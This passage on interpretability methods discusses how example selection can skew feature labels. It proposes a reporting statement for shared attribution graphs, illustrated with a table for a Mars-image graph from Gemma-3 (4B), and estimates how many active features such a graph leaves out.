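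Feature labels need care because the choice of examples can skew them. To interpret the features in a graph for a picture of a sea otter, researchers added 30 more otter pictures to the examples they examined. This made them more certain of what the features did, but it also made otters more likely to appear among each feature's strongest examples, so a feature for wet fur could look like an otter feature.

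### A statement to accompany a shared graph

A short statement next to the link would let readers judge a graph without having to work out how its author made it. The table shows what to include, using the Mars graph from the main text of Yang and colleagues' paper as an example.

| What to state | Entry for the Mars graph |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Gemma-3 (4B), instruction-tuned; a picture of Mars and "This is the planet" |
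| Transcoders | PLTs with TopK, about 164,000 features per layer, 48 active per token; trained on text, captioned images and questions about images |
| Replacement and completeness scores of the full graph | Not reported |
| The same scores after pruning, with removed nodes counted as errors | Not reported |
| Limits and thresholds | At most 7,500 features and ten outputs; 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges |
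| Grouping and labels | People grouped features with similar functions, using their strongest examples and some images related to the prompt |
| What the graph hides | Probably about 98% of the features active on the picture; inactive features; why the model attended where it did |
| Tests on the original model | None; swapping Mars features for Earth features changed the replacement model's output |

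The 98% is an estimate. Gemma turns the picture into 256 tokens, and each token could have 48 active features in each of 34 layers, or about 418,000 in all. The limit of 7,500 excludes nearly all of these before pruning begins. Most of them may not matter, but a reader can't tell how much influence they had without the scores.

If the author has tested the graph on the original model, the last entry should include the random controls and failed attempts. The first step for the Mars graph would be to repeat the swap with Gemma's own MLPs in place. Yang and colleagues have released their code and transcoders, so others can run this test and calculate the missing scores.
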